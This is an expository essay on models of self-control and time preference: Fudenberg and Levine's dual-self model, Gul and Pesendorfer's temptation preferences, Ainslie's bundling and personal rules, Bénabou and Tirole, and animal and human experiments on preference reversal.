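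For a person who lives indefinitely, with logarithmic utility and no income except the return on savings, the best plan is to save the same fraction of wealth in every period:

savings rate = δ / (1 + γ(1 − δ))

With δ = 0.95, she spends 5 per cent of her wealth each period if γ = 0 and about 9.5 per cent if γ = 1.

A person can avoid the extra spending by deciding how much to spend while nothing is tempting her. Fudenberg and Levine imagine her going to a bank before a nightclub. Nothing at the bank tempts her short-run self, so her long-run self withdraws exactly what it wants her to spend that night. At the nightclub the short-run self spends it all, and she doesn't need any self-control. But if she unexpectedly receives a little cash at the nightclub, she spends that too, though she would have saved most of it had it gone into her bank account.

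Fudenberg and Levine use their dual-self model to explain why people are so cautious about small bets. Matthew Rabin had shown that if someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $105 at every level of wealth below $350,000, the standard theory implies that with $340,000 she would also turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or gaining $635,670. Hardly anyone would refuse the second bet. In the dual-self model, she judges the small bet against the cash in her pocket, because she would spend a small gain that night. If she would spend the whole gain, she refuses the bet whenever she is carrying $2,100 or less. She judges the large bet against her wealth, and accepts it if she has at least $4,026.

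Laws that restrict sales can backfire for a related reason. Some smokers buy single packs, even though cartons are cheaper per cigarette, to avoid having many cigarettes at home. If shops could sell cigarettes only on the first day of the month, these smokers might stock up for the month and then smoke more. Fudenberg and Levine do not predict that smoking would rise overall, since other people might smoke less or quit.

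In a related model by Jess Benhabib and Alberto Bisin, self-control is all or nothing. Cues in the environment tempt the person at random, and a "cognitive control center" takes over only when giving in would do enough harm to justify the effort. The impulsive side can look ahead, and in one version it does so as if the control center will never restrain it. Fudenberg and Levine doubt that it could learn to behave this way, because it would need experience of a life without self-control, which the person is not living.

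### Mental load and the length of a period

If self-control takes mental effort, other mental work should make it harder. Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin tested this in 1999 by asking people to memorise a number and remember it while walking to another room. On the way, participants chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. With the real desserts in front of them, 63 per cent of those remembering seven digits chose the cake, against 41 per cent of those remembering two. When participants saw only photographs, the figures were 45 and 42 per cent, and the difference was not statistically significant.

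Fudenberg and Levine explain the result by making the cost of self-control convex, so resisting twice the temptation is more than twice as hard. Remembering the number uses the same mental resources as self-control, which moves the person to a steeper part of the cost curve. But they acknowledge that the result also fits a model in which the cost is linear and γ rises with mental load. It would also fit the beta–delta model if load lowered β. The experiment is good evidence that resisting cake takes effort, but weaker evidence that a second self makes that effort.

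Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, corrected two faults in their earlier model. First, its predictions depended too much on the length of a period, which the modeller chooses. A short-run self that cared only about the current period would resist any commitment made in the same period as the temptation, but would not mind one made a period earlier, whether a period was a day or a minute. Second, the model implied that the interest rate people demand for waiting drops once, after the first period, and then stays constant. But when Joel Myerson and Leonard Green asked people what sum now would be as good as $1,000 after various delays, the implied annual rate kept falling, from 132 per cent over the first week to about 41 per cent between one month and six, and under 10 per cent after three years.

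The 2012 model therefore has "shorter-run" selves that care about the future, but less than the long-run self does. If the long-run self discounts by δ per period, the shorter-run selves discount by δ × μ, where μ (mu) is below 1. Rewards then become gradually less tempting as their delay grows, so the interest rate also falls gradually.

Suppose a woman has a bottle of wine, δ = 0.9 and δ × μ = 0.45, and the self-control cost of resisting equals what her shorter-run self loses by it. Drinking the wine is worth 1 to her shorter-run self but −3 to her long-run self, which also counts the consequences. Pouring it away has a self-control cost of 1, which is better than losing 3. If she leaves the bottle in the cupboard instead, her shorter-run self still expects to drink it tomorrow, which is worth 0.45 to it today. Resisting for one day therefore has a cost of only 0.55, but this recurs every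 day, for a discounted total of 0.55 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.5. Because 5.5 is more than 3, she does better to drink the wine if she can't get rid of it.

The convex costs caused the other fault. A person who met two temptations at once might give in to one, yet resist both if they came in separate periods, even only a second apart. Fudenberg and Levine dealt with this by adding a stock of mental resources that self-control uses up and that recovers over time. Two temptations in quick succession then draw on nearly the same stock, so she responds much as if they had come together.

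### Is a second self necessary?

Fudenberg and Levine begin their 2006 paper with a remark by D. McIntosh that Thaler and Shefrin had also quoted. McIntosh thought self-control a paradoxical idea unless the psyche contains more than one "energy system". Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, showed that one person with a single, stable preference ordering can exhibit it too. The ordering ranks menus, which are sets of options from which the person will choose later. The value of a menu A is

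U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

where x and y can each be any option on the menu. The function u gives the commitment ranking, which is how she ranks the options when each is the only one available. The function v measures how tempting they are.

Suppose that for a salad u = 5 and v = 1, and that for a burger u = 1 and v = 4.

| Menu | Highest u + v | Highest v | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
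| Salad only | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Salad and burger | 6 (she eats the salad) | 4 | 2 |
| Burger only | 5 | 4 | 1 |

She chooses the salad from the full menu, but resisting the burger lowers her utility by 4 − 1 = 3. So she would prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve burgers, even though she wouldn't order one. If the burger were more tempting, with v = 6, she would eat it, and the full menu would be worth 7 − 6 = 1, the same as a menu with only the burger.

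One axiom behind the formula is set betweenness. If she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, then a menu combining them is no better than A and no worse than B. In the standard theory, the combined menu is exactly as good as A, because she can ignore whatever B adds. In the beta–delta model, a sophisticated person values the full menu at either 5 or 1, depending on what she expects her later self to eat. A value in between, such as 2, means she expects to resist and to find resisting unpleasant. In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* (2002), Gul and Pesendorfer report that, in finite settings, their approach can reproduce all the behaviour that the time-inconsistent models generate and can also represent self-control.

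*Self-Control and the Theory of Consumption* (2002) extends the model to an unlimited number of periods. Only immediate consumption is tempting in this version, which is enough to produce preference reversals even though the person's preferences never change. Like the dinner guest who wanted the cashews in another room, she cares about what she could have consumed as well as what she did consume. She looks inconsistent only to an observer who ignores the options she turned down.

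The simplest dual-self model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms, as the restaurant example illustrates. Suppose the salad gives 1 unit of pleasure now and 4 units of benefit later, and the burger gives 4 now and −3 later. The long-run self adds these up and values the meals at 5 and 1, while the short-run self compares only the present pleasures, 1 and 4. With γ = 1, the long-run self loses 4 − 1 = 3 units by making the short-run self eat the salad. The three menus are again worth 5 (salad only), 2 (both) and 1 (burger only). An observer could not tell from her choices of restaurant and meal whether she has two selves or one self that dislikes resisting temptation. Fudenberg and Levine say their model could equally describe a single self whose behaviour results from two interacting subsystems.

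Convex costs might seem to break the tie, because they violate one of the axioms. Suppose the cost is the square of the temptation resisted. Broccoli is worth 10 and has a temptation of 0, frozen yogurt is worth 8 and has a temptation of 1, and ice cream is worth 0 and has a temptation of 3. If only broccoli and yogurt are available, broccoli is worth 10 − 1² = 9 after the cost and yogurt is worth 8, so she chooses broccoli. If ice cream is also available, broccoli is worth 10 − 3² = 1 and yogurt is worth 8 − 2² = 4, so she chooses yogurt. Adding ice cream has changed her choice between the other two. This could not happen with a linear cost, because a stronger temptation would reduce the value of broccoli and yogurt by the same amount.

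But economists can relax the axioms without adding a self. In *Menu-Dependent Self-Control*, Noor and Takeoka (2015) generalised Gul and Pesendorfer's model so that self-control weakens in the presence of temptation, which allows for choices like the yogurt. In *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009) examined what else temptation can explain in an otherwise standard rational agent. They also used the broccoli and yogurt case, and explained it by supposing that the person is unsure beforehand what will tempt her. Evidence of this kind can show that one cost function fits better than another, but each cost function can be interpreted as describing either one self or two.

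Even in models with several agents, the number of agents is partly a matter of convenience. When Shefrin extends his model to many goods, he gives each good its own doer in every period, so a person who buys 20 goods over 50 periods has 1,000 doers. Fudenberg and Levine hope that introspection and brain imaging will help where choices alone do not.

### Where the planner's authority comes from

Thaler and Shefrin compare the planner to a firm's owners and the doers to its managers. Owners may overrule managers because the firm belongs to them, but nothing in the model explains what gives the planner similar authority over the doers. Adding a planner therefore only appears to settle which of a person's preferences should prevail. Thaler and Shefrin also don't derive the planner's willpower from the doers' motives, and Ainslie rejects the idea of a separate planner with a motive force of its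 own.

The best argument for favoring the planner is that it considers every doer's utility, while each doer considers only its own. Fudenberg and Levine similarly call the long-run self's utility the obvious measure of welfare, since that self enjoys the same things as the short-run selves. They accept that the choice would be less obvious if the two disagreed about present pleasures. But even selves with the same pleasures disagree about how much the future should count, and these models assume the planner's weights are correct. Shefrin treats the planner as the rational part of the person, but acknowledges Kahneman's point that deliberate thinking is not perfectly rational.

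Gul and Pesendorfer's model has no planner, but they describe the commitment ranking, u, as the person's long-run self-interest. Formally, u is only her ranking of menus that contain a single option. Schelling's dieter, who is starving out of vanity, would fit the same formula, with a high u for an empty plate and a high v for dinner with friends. He would value an evening alone with no food in the house at 5, and each meal he refused would count as self-control in the model.

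## How can willpower arise when no self is in charge?

Ainslie's theory has no planner, so he has to explain willpower using the same motives that willpower controls. He calls the theory picoeconomics, the study of how successive motivational states within one person deal with each other. His explanation also has to fit the psychologist William James's 1890 description of an act of will, in which "both alternatives are steadily held in view", so the person knows what she is giving up. Hiding the cashews doesn't fit that description, and neither does thinking about something else until dinner is over.

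### A market without a manager

As Ainslie argued in *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (2003), a person's possible actions compete much as goods do in a market. She does whatever promises the most reward at that moment, after discounting for delay. No part of her supervises the competition. The apparent governing ego is a by-product of this competition, and Ainslie compares it to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

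With exponential discounting, the motive with the more valuable reward would win at every delay, and the other would soon fade away because it was never rewarded. Hyperbolic discounting lets both survive. In the example with k = 0.2, the interest in the 100 prevails until five days before the 50 is due, and the interest in the 50 prevails after that. In *Intertemporal Bargaining in Habit*, Ainslie (2016) points out that an interest in a smaller-sooner reward can survive many defeats because it regains strength whenever the reward is near. Neither interest can get rid of the other, so each has to allow for the other's return.

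Ainslie also objects to treating one interest as the planner and another as the doer, since the same interest can take both roles. The wish for revenge on a rival is short-sighted compared with the wish to stay on good terms with people, but far-sighted compared with the urge to strike too soon. Someone who wants revenge must control that urge, and perhaps an urge to panic as well. If planning required a special faculty that only the longest-range interest had, the vengeful person could not wait for the right moment.

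### The arithmetic of bundling

People often want one thing as a policy and another in the case at hand. *Framing as a mechanism to overcome the temptation of bad habits* (2025) gives the example of a smoker who might pay money to be sure of quitting for good but still strongly wants the next cigarette. Ainslie's explanation of how people can stick to the policy starts with bundling, or choosing between whole series of rewards instead of between two single rewards.

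Suppose that every ten days the person can choose between 50 at once and 100 ten days later. If she had to choose for the whole series today, she would compare the sum of the discounted 50s with that of the discounted 100s. With k = 0.2, the 50s are worth 50 + 50/3 + 50/5 + ..., and the 100s are worth 100/3 + 100/5 + 100/7 + ....

| Pairs in the series | All the 50s, hyperbolic (k = 0.2) | All the 100s, hyperbolic | All the 50s, exponential (δ = 0.9) | All the 100s, exponential |
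|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 | 34.9 |
| 5 | 89.4 | 87.8 | 76.4 | 53.3 |
| 6 | 93.9 | 95.5 | 76.6 | 53.4 |
| 10 | 106.7 | 118.1 | 76.8 | 53.5 |

Under hyperbolic discounting, she prefers the 50s in a series of up to five pairs and the 100s in a series of six or more. The 50 is worth more only in the first pair, by 16.7 units. In every later pair, both rewards are far enough away that the 100 is worth more. The difference is only three or four units a pair, but over five later pairs it adds up to 18.3, which is more than the 16.7 lost on the first.

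Bundling does not change which reward is preferred under exponential discounting. The ratio between the two rewards' discounted values is the same at every distance, so with δ = 0.9 the 100s are worth 0.70 times as much as the 50s, whether in a single pair or a series of any length.

Ainslie thinks that beta–delta discounting also predicts too little bundling to explain willpower. He imagines a series of rewards of 10, ten days apart, with the first one ten days away and worth 1 today. Under steep exponential discounting, four rewards are together worth 1.11, and adding more would never bring the total to 1.2. Under hyperbolic discounting, four are worth 2.15 and ten are worth 3.08.

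But this result depends on the steep rate. Suppose β = 0.4 and δ = 1. With a single pair, the person takes the 50, because the 100 is worth only 40 to her. With two pairs, the 50s are worth 50 + 20 = 70 and the 100s are worth 40 + 40 = 80, so she already prefers to wait. Ainslie accepts that a beta–delta discounter who was patient about the future could behave like this. But he objects that infants and animals discount steeply, so a theory of self-control should explain where the patience comes from and not assume it. An experiment in which bundling makes people more patient is therefore evidence against exponential discounting, but not against the beta–delta model.

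### Each choice as a test case

Outside an experiment, a person doesn't have to choose for the whole series at once. She can plan to take the 50 today and the 100 every time after that. In the series of six, this plan is worth 50 + 62.2 = 112.2, more than the 95.5 from always waiting. She can make the same plan on the next occasion.

In Ainslie's account, she holds back because she has reason to doubt the second half of the plan. She cannot directly control what she will do in ten days, and her best evidence about it is what she does today in the same situation. If she takes the 50 now, she should expect to take it next time too. She therefore compares a series of 50s with a series of 100s, and in a series of six or more she waits. Ainslie calls this recursive self-prediction, because her forecast of her own behaviour influences her choice, and the choice then changes the forecast. When she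 treats each choice as a test of whether she will keep to the whole series, she is following a personal rule.

She can have reason to wait even if a lapse would not make further lapses certain. Waiting today is worth 16.7 less to her than giving in, and in the series of six, keeping to the 100s afterwards is worth 18.3 more than taking the 50s. If she expects to do one or the other throughout, she will wait today only if a lapse would lower her chance of keeping to the 100s by more than 91 percentage points. She has more reason to wait when she sees a longer series at stake. In a series of twenty, the later 100s are worth 43.1 more than the later 50s, so a fall of 39 points is enough.

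Ainslie compares the successive selves to players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. Players who expect to meet again can keep cooperating, because defecting today would lose them the other's cooperation later. Similarly, each self would most like to indulge while the later ones abstain, but would rather they all abstain than all indulge.

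John Monterosso, a psychologist who has worked with Ainslie, devised a thought experiment to isolate the role of self-prediction. A smoker who is trying to quit craves a cigarette. If an angel tells her that she will smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does now, refusing this cigarette seems pointless. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, the cigarette seems harmless. Resisting makes sense to her only if her later smoking is still in doubt. A single cigarette has almost no effect on her health, so Ainslie concludes that it matters to her as a precedent.

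### Prediction and causation

The philosopher Michael Bratman objected in 1999 that a present choice may predict later choices without causing them. A falling barometer predicts rain, but holding the needle up won't prevent it. If tonight's drink is only a sign of what kind of drinker someone is, refusing it will make her more optimistic about next week without making her any more sober then. Bratman and others have also objected to the comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, arguing that tomorrow's self has no motive to punish today's.

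Ainslie (2021), in *Willpower with and without effort*, answers that loss of confidence has the same effect as retaliation. If someone trying to stay sober drinks tonight, she will remember it tomorrow and think she is less likely to stay sober in the long run. With less sobriety to look forward to, she has less to lose by drinking again. Tonight's choice therefore helps cause tomorrow's by changing what she expects of herself.

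This answers Bratman well if later selves do react to the record in this way, but Monterosso's angel doesn't show that they do. Suppose the smoker's genes alone determine whether she will smoke next year, and she doesn't know which genes she has. Her later smoking is then in doubt, as Ainslie requires, but refusing tonight's cigarette would do nothing to prevent it. Resisting is worthwhile only if her later choices depend on this one.

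Whether the drinker's later choices depend on tonight's is partly up to her. In the earlier exercise example with no last day, always exercising was an equilibrium because every self expected a single lapse to end the series, but never exercising was an equilibrium too. Similarly, tonight's choice matters as a precedent only if she expects her later selves to treat it as one. If she expected them to ignore it, she could sensibly ignore it herself. Ainslie's theory explains how a resolution can last once she believes in it, but is less clear about how she comes to believe in it.

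Ainslie accepts that his theory cannot predict a single outcome from a person's incentives. He thinks this is why economists have avoided the theory, but he considers the unpredictability an advantage. In *Intertemporal Bargaining in Addiction* (2013), he argues that recursive self-prediction is the likely source of the feeling that the will is free. But a theory that allows a person's resolve either to hold or to collapse is hard to test by observing which happens.

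### Willpower as a reputation with oneself

The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole published another explanation of personal rules in 2004. Ainslie reports that they accept most of his account, including the idea that rules are contracts a person has reason to keep, but base theirs on beta–delta discounting. In their model, people do not know exactly how strong their present bias is and remember past feelings badly, so they have to judge their willpower by their past actions.

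A simplified example shows how this can motivate self-control. Exercising lowers a person's utility by 6 today and raises it by 8 tomorrow, with δ = 1. Her β is either 0.7 or 0.4. Today she can feel how strong the temptation is, but tomorrow she will remember only whether she exercised. She will then decide whether to enter a race, which would bring her a later benefit of 3 if her β is 0.7 but waste her money if it is 0.4.

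- If her β is 0.7, the exercise alone is worth −6 + 0.7 × 8 = −0.4 to her today. But exercising will also give her the confidence to enter the race, which adds 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. She exercises.
- If her β is 0.4, the exercise is worth −2.8, and the race could add at most 1.2. She stays at home.

Tomorrow she can correctly infer her type from whether she exercised today. If she has the higher β, she exercises today only to protect her reputation with herself.

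In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a person has something definite to learn about herself, because her present bias doesn't depend on what she believes. This makes it clearer than in Ainslie's theory why one choice is evidence about the next. In Ainslie's theory, she could know her discount curve exactly and still be unsure what she will do, because that depends on whether she keeps trusting her personal rule.

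Ainslie thinks Bénabou and Tirole's explanation is roundabout, since people should eventually learn how strong their cravings are. He notes that addicts often anticipate their lapses well enough to take precautions. But an addict can do this by remembering how often she has given in, even if she doesn't remember how the craving felt, and Bénabou and Tirole assume that memory works this way. Ainslie also objects that they attribute impulses to the arousal of appetite. Putting off a tax return doesn't involve an aroused appetite, so arousal can't explain every failure of self-control.

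### Bundling in the laboratory

Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello ran the best-known test with people in 2001. They first used an auction to find the smallest immediate sum that each student preferred to a larger, later one. The same choice was then offered five times, several days apart. One group decided separately each time, while a second group made one decision at the start that applied to all five. Many more students waited for the larger sums when they chose for the whole series, and the result was similar when the rewards were slices of pizza.

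In a third group, the students made each choice separately, but the experimenters suggested that their current choice was the best indication of how they would choose every time. Their patience fell between that of the other two groups. This condition comes closest to Ainslie's theory of willpower, because the students remained free to change their minds. The second group had made a commitment, so their choices show that rewards add up, but not that a precedent can sustain a series of choices. Even in the third group, some students may have taken the suggestion as a hint about how they ought to choose.

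Rats also become more patient when each choice determines a series of rewards. Ainslie and Monterosso (2003), in *Building blocks of self-control*, gave eight rats a choice between two levers. One delivered 150 microlitres of sugar water after three seconds, and the other delivered between 25 and 150 microlitres immediately. Each press produced one reward in the single condition and three identical rewards, six seconds apart, in the bundled condition. The experiment ran for 72 sessions, in the order single, bundled, bundled, single, so that gradual changes in the rats' behaviour would not favour either condition.

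The rats chose the delayed reward more often in the bundled condition, in both the first half of the experiment (p < 0.001) and the second (p = 0.03). The difference was clearest when the immediate reward was 50, 75 or 100 microlitres, because the rats strongly preferred one option at the other sizes. They drank about the same number of rewards per session in both conditions, 54 and 56 on average. The result suggests that bundling does not depend on culture or on an explicit idea of self-control. But the rats presumably did not see their choices as precedents, so the experiment supports only the first half of Ainslie's theory.

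Later experiments with people have mostly had similar results. In 2010, Andre Hofmeyr, Ainslie and two colleagues repeated the money experiment with students, half of whom smoked. The students made four choices, two weeks apart. Smokers were more patient when they chose for the whole series, and also when the experimenters suggested that their first choice would predict the rest. Neither condition made any difference to the non-smokers. *Behavioral trainings and manipulations to reduce delay discounting*, a 2019 systematic review, included four bundling experiments, three of which showed an effect.

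*Choice bundling, unpacked* (2021) reported that longer bundles also have a larger effect. In the study, 252 adults answered online questions about hypothetical sums. In the simplest condition, they chose between $500 now and $1,000 later, and the experimenters varied the delay until the two were equally attractive. In the others, each option was split into three or nine equal payments.

| Payments in the bundle | Delay at which the options were equally attractive |
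|---|---|
| 1 | 266 days |
| 3 | 443 days |
| 9 | 715 days |

On average, the results were close to what the hyperbolic formula predicts, but they varied too much from person to person to confirm it. The same research group then tested 302 people who smoked at least ten cigarettes a day. In *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022) found that bundling increased the weight smokers gave to delayed gains, and increased the weight they gave to delayed losses even more. They suggest that treatments might emphasise both the accumulated benefits of quitting and the accumulated harm of continuing.

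In both of these online studies, one choice fixed the whole series, so neither tested whether people keep a series going by treating each choice as a precedent. A 2019 experiment by Yves Le Yaouanq and Peter Schwardmann came closer to testing this. Two hundred adults did a long, boring task twice, a week apart. Beforehand, they stated how much they intended to do, how much they thought they would do, and how much they expected to revise these figures after the first session. They showed little awareness that their behaviour in the first session would help predict their behaviour in the second. Ainslie replies that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably did not regard their intentions as resolutions. This is a fair point, but recursive self-prediction still has little direct experimental support. Ainslie himself described the effects in the two student experiments as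 "not dramatic", and blamed the short series and small rewards.

### Resolve, suppression and habit

In his earlier work, Ainslie used "willpower" only for self-control through personal rules. He now calls this resolve and distinguishes it from suppression. He compares the mind to a legislature considering an unpopular measure. Resolve is like supporters attaching the measure to a larger bill that most members like, because it adds later rewards to the present choice. Suppression is like the chair refusing to let opponents speak, because it keeps a temptation out of consideration by diverting attention from it or damping the appetite for it.

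People use suppression constantly. Someone jumping over a puddle, for example, has to ignore an itch and must not reconsider halfway across. Even pigeons can suppress an impulse for a few seconds. When Ainslie rewarded them for not pecking a key, some pecked at the wall beside it or turned around. Suppression is less useful for staying sober, because a person cannot avoid thinking about drink for months. Resolve can last much longer, since the person can think about the temptation and still prefer the whole series of larger, later rewards. The two can also work together when suppression handles a sudden craving and the rule supplies the reason to resist.

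Ainslie thinks suppression always takes effort, but resolve takes little when the person is sure that she will keep her rule. He thinks Fudenberg and Levine, and Gul and Pesendorfer, confuse the size of a temptation with the effort of resisting it. In their formulas, giving up a more tempting option always takes more effort. Ainslie cites studies by Reuven Dar and colleagues, who found that Orthodox Jews who never smoke on the Sabbath had no urge to smoke that day, although they had strong urges on other days. The same was true of flight attendants during flights. The Orthodox Jews are stronger evidence for Ainslie because they could have smoked, while the economists' models also predict that abstaining takes no effort when smoking is impossible, as it was for the flight attendants.

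In *Resolve is always effortful*, the philosophers Olivier Massin and Bastien Gauchot (2021) accept the distinction between resolve and suppression but argue that all resolve takes effort. In their view, people who resist without effort are relying on a habit that earlier acts of resolve established. Ainslie also thinks that resolve produces habits, so his disagreement with them is partly about what to call the later, easier stage. But he denies that such a habit runs on its own.

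To support this, Ainslie separates routine habits from good ones. A person who always dresses in the same order can change it for a week and then easily go back. A person who runs every morning feels that she needs an excuse to miss a day. If a storm keeps her indoors, her habit is safe, but if she stays in because she doesn't feel like running, she may soon stop altogether, however many times she has run before. Repetition alone does not explain why her reason for missing a day matters so much. A personal rule does, because missing a run in a storm gives her no evidence about what she will do in good weather. A bad habit, in this scheme, is an impulsive behaviour that a person would prefer, in advance, to avoid.

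### Bright lines, lapses and compulsion

Personal rules are vulnerable to exceptions. An alcoholic may reason that a drink on New Year's Eve will not affect the rest of the year. But the same argument works for her birthday, then for a friend's birthday, then for Saturdays. If she can believe in an exception, she expects to drink now and still stay sober later, the plan worth 112.2 in the example. Temptation therefore depends on both how close the drink is and how good her excuses are.

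Some rules have a bright line, a boundary that leaves little room for argument. The line between some alcohol and none is bright, but a dieter has to eat something, and no calorie limit is obviously the right one. Ainslie thinks this helps explain why most smokers and about half of alcoholics stop, while only about 5 per cent of overweight dieters lose weight for good. Other differences between food and drugs may account for some of the gap, since people can't stop getting hungry.

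Alcoholics Anonymous tells members to avoid even the first drink, because it teaches that alcoholics cannot drink in moderation and that a single drink will lead to a binge. Ainslie interprets its advice to admit helplessness as a way to prevent bargaining over exceptions, because every choice about drinking then puts the person's whole sobriety at stake. In a commentary on his 2021 article, the anthropologists Pamela Acquaro and Richard Sosis complain that he pays too little attention to culture. They describe a technique that members call "playing the tape through", in which an alcoholic who craves a drink imagines everything from the first sip to the consequences. A group can teach people both a rule and a way to keep it, so they do not have to discover either for themselves. This may also help explain how someone with a long record of failure comes to believe in a new resolution.

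The stakes that make a rule strong also make a lapse more damaging. Recovering addicts who give in once often lose confidence suddenly and relapse completely. Psychologists call this the abstinence violation effect, and researchers have also described it in dieters and smokers. To resist in the series of twenty choices, the person needed to believe that giving in would lower her chance of keeping to the 100s by at least 39 percentage points. Suppose that after several lapses she puts that chance at one in three at most, even if she resists today. Giving in can then lower it by no more than about 33 points, so she takes the 50, even though her discount curve and the rewards have not changed.

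A 1977 experiment gives this explanation some support. Stephen Maisto and colleagues found that alcoholics' craving after a drink depended on whether they believed it contained alcohol, not on whether it did. This rules out a purely chemical trigger, but it does not show that the drinkers had lost faith in a rule, since they may have felt craving simply because they expected alcohol to cause it.

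Ainslie describes how people limit the damage from a lapse by giving up on self-control in one area to protect it in others. A student who loses her nerve when she tries to speak in class might take this as a sign that she will never overcome her fear of strangers. If she decides that she just can't talk in class, the failure is weaker evidence about her courage elsewhere, but she also stops trying. Ainslie thinks many addictions become entrenched this way. People can also avoid noticing a lapse, as when a drinker doesn't count her drinks. This protects her confidence for a while but makes her record less reliable as evidence of what she will do.

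Rules can also work too well, because a person who sees a choice mainly as a precedent pays less attention to the merits of the options themselves. Ainslie calls such people lawyerly, and thinks the word "compulsive" fits this pattern better than it fits strong motivation alone. Rules can also become linked, so that missing a workout seems to threaten the effort to give up cigarettes. A runner may then train on an injured ankle because missing a day would cast doubt on her whole record of keeping her rules.

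The injured runner should clearly rest, since following her rule now damages the fitness she adopted it for. A harder case is someone who keeps all her rules, stays healthy and solvent, and enjoys very little. Ainslie treats a person's longest-range interest as the basic test of rationality, but he also counts this loss of enjoyment as a drawback of willpower. His bargaining model can explain why she keeps her rules without a planner to enforce them, but not why her longest-range interest should determine how much present enjoyment she gives up.

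## Do behaviour and brain studies show divided selves?

Economists and psychologists built most of these models to explain preference reversals, but for a long time they had better evidence of reversals in pigeons than in people. Human studies usually asked people on a single day about rewards with different delays, as Ainslie does with his cheques. A more direct test offers people the same choice twice, once when the rewards are far off and once when they are near.

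### Pigeons that remove their own options

Howard Rachlin and Leonard Green ran the best-known early test in 1972. Their pigeons could peck one key for two seconds' access to grain at once, or another for four seconds' access after a four-second wait. The pigeons always took the smaller-sooner reward. Rachlin and Green then added an earlier choice between two keys. After a delay of T seconds, one key led to the same pair of options and the other led to the larger-later reward alone. The pigeons chose the first key when T was short, and then took the smaller reward, but they chose the second key when T was long, which prevented them from taking the smaller reward later.

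Hyperbolic discounting predicts this switch. According to an estimate quoted in *Reassessing intertemporal choice*, the first second of delay takes away 75 per cent of the value of food for a pigeon, which in the hyperbolic formula means that k = 3 per second. Seen from T seconds away, the two rewards are equally attractive when

2 / (1 + 3T) = 4 / (1 + 3(T + 4))

This gives T = 3.7 seconds. Any further away, the pigeon should prefer to commit itself.

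Ainslie published a similar experiment in 1974. His ten pigeons got a little food at once if they pecked a key, and more food later if they left it alone. Most pecked on more than 95 per cent of trials. Ainslie then gave them a chance to peck a key of another colour beforehand, which stopped the tempting one from becoming available. Three of the ten learned to peck this earlier key consistently, and they did not peck it when it had no such effect. These three seem unlikely to have had a far-sighted planner. At each moment, they may simply have pecked for whatever was worth most to them given the delay before the food, and one option was to restrict their own later behaviour.

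In 1987 James Mazur tested the shape of the discount curve in pigeons. They chose between two seconds of grain after a fixed delay and six seconds of grain after a longer delay, which he adjusted until they had no preference. He then repeated this with different fixed delays. If discounting is exponential, each second added to the fixed delay should require one more second on the longer delay to keep the pigeons indifferent. If it is hyperbolic and value is proportional to the amount of grain, it should require three. Mazur found that it required more than one. The beta–delta formula also predicts one second when both rewards are delayed, so the pigeons' behaviour is closer to Ainslie's curve than to Laibson's.

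It is less clear that the pigeons were favouring the present over the future. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* describes three experiments in which rats took the larger, later reward only 20 per cent of the time and pigeons 3 per cent, although it provided three times as much food. But animals in these experiments respond almost entirely to the delay before food and hardly at all to the wait after it. They may never learn that taking the quick reward means a longer wait for the next trial. People, too, chose better when the researchers presented the decision as a foraging problem instead of a standard self-control task.

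### Asking the same person twice

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, offered free snacks to 200 people at their workplaces in Amsterdam. Each person chose a snack to receive at a set time a week later. The options were apples, bananas, crisps, coated nuts and two kinds of chocolate bar. When the researchers returned the next week, they brought all the snacks and asked what each person wanted now. If anyone mentioned the earlier choice, the researchers said it didn't matter.

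In advance, 99 of the 200 people chose fruit. On the day, about 70 of those 99 took an unhealthy snack instead, while only about five of the 101 who had chosen an unhealthy snack switched to fruit. If people had been changing their minds at random, similar numbers would have switched in each direction.

Both snacks arrived at the same time, so this was not literally a choice between an earlier and a later reward. Read and van Leeuwen point out that each snack brings some of its benefit at once and some later. In their example, fruit is worth 25 when the person eats it and 200 afterwards, while chocolate is worth 100 at each time. With β = 0.5 and δ = 1, the values on the day are

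fruit: 25 + 0.5 × 200 = 125

chocolate: 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 150

In advance, β halves everything, so the fruit is worth 112.5 and the chocolate 100. She orders the fruit and eats the chocolate.

Hunger could have produced the same result if people ordered after lunch and ate in the late afternoon. Read and van Leeuwen therefore varied the time of day for both choices, with 50 people in each group.

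| When choosing in advance | When choosing on the day | Chose fruit in advance | Of these, switched to an unhealthy snack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 22% | 82% |
| After lunch | Hungry | 44% | 82% |
| Hungry | After lunch | 56% | 69% |
| After lunch | After lunch | 74% | 62% |

Hunger strongly affected what people ordered, but people who were about equally hungry on both occasions still switched. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. These smokers know exactly how strong the craving is, because they are feeling it, but they ask a future self to put up with it.

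The advance choices may partly reflect what people like to tell a stranger. In another Dutch study, far fewer people changed their choice, although the changes again went mostly one way. About half of the participants said they would choose fruit, and 27 per cent switched to a sweet snack a week later. Over 90 per cent of those who had intended to eat a sweet snack did so (Nutrition Insight, *Inconsistency found between healthful snack choice intentions and actual behavior*, 2008).

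In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) estimated β itself from people's choices about when to do tedious work. They recruited 102 people at Berkeley for seven weeks and promised them $100 at the end. The tasks were copying rows of blurry Greek letters and clearing lines in the computer game Tetris, and each took a little under a minute. In week 1, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at five exchange rates. At one rate, each task they did in week 2 saved them 1.5 tasks in week 3. In week 2 they made the same decisions again, with the earlier batch now due that day. A random draw then picked one decision from either week, and participants had to carry it out.

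The 80 people in the main analysis assigned an average of 26.6 tasks to week 2 when they decided a week ahead, but 24.1 when they decided on the day. This implies a β of 0.89 for effort. Most of them also divided $20 between an earlier and a later cash payment. For money, β was 0.97 overall. In choices with a three-week gap it was 0.99, which is statistically indistinguishable from no present bias.

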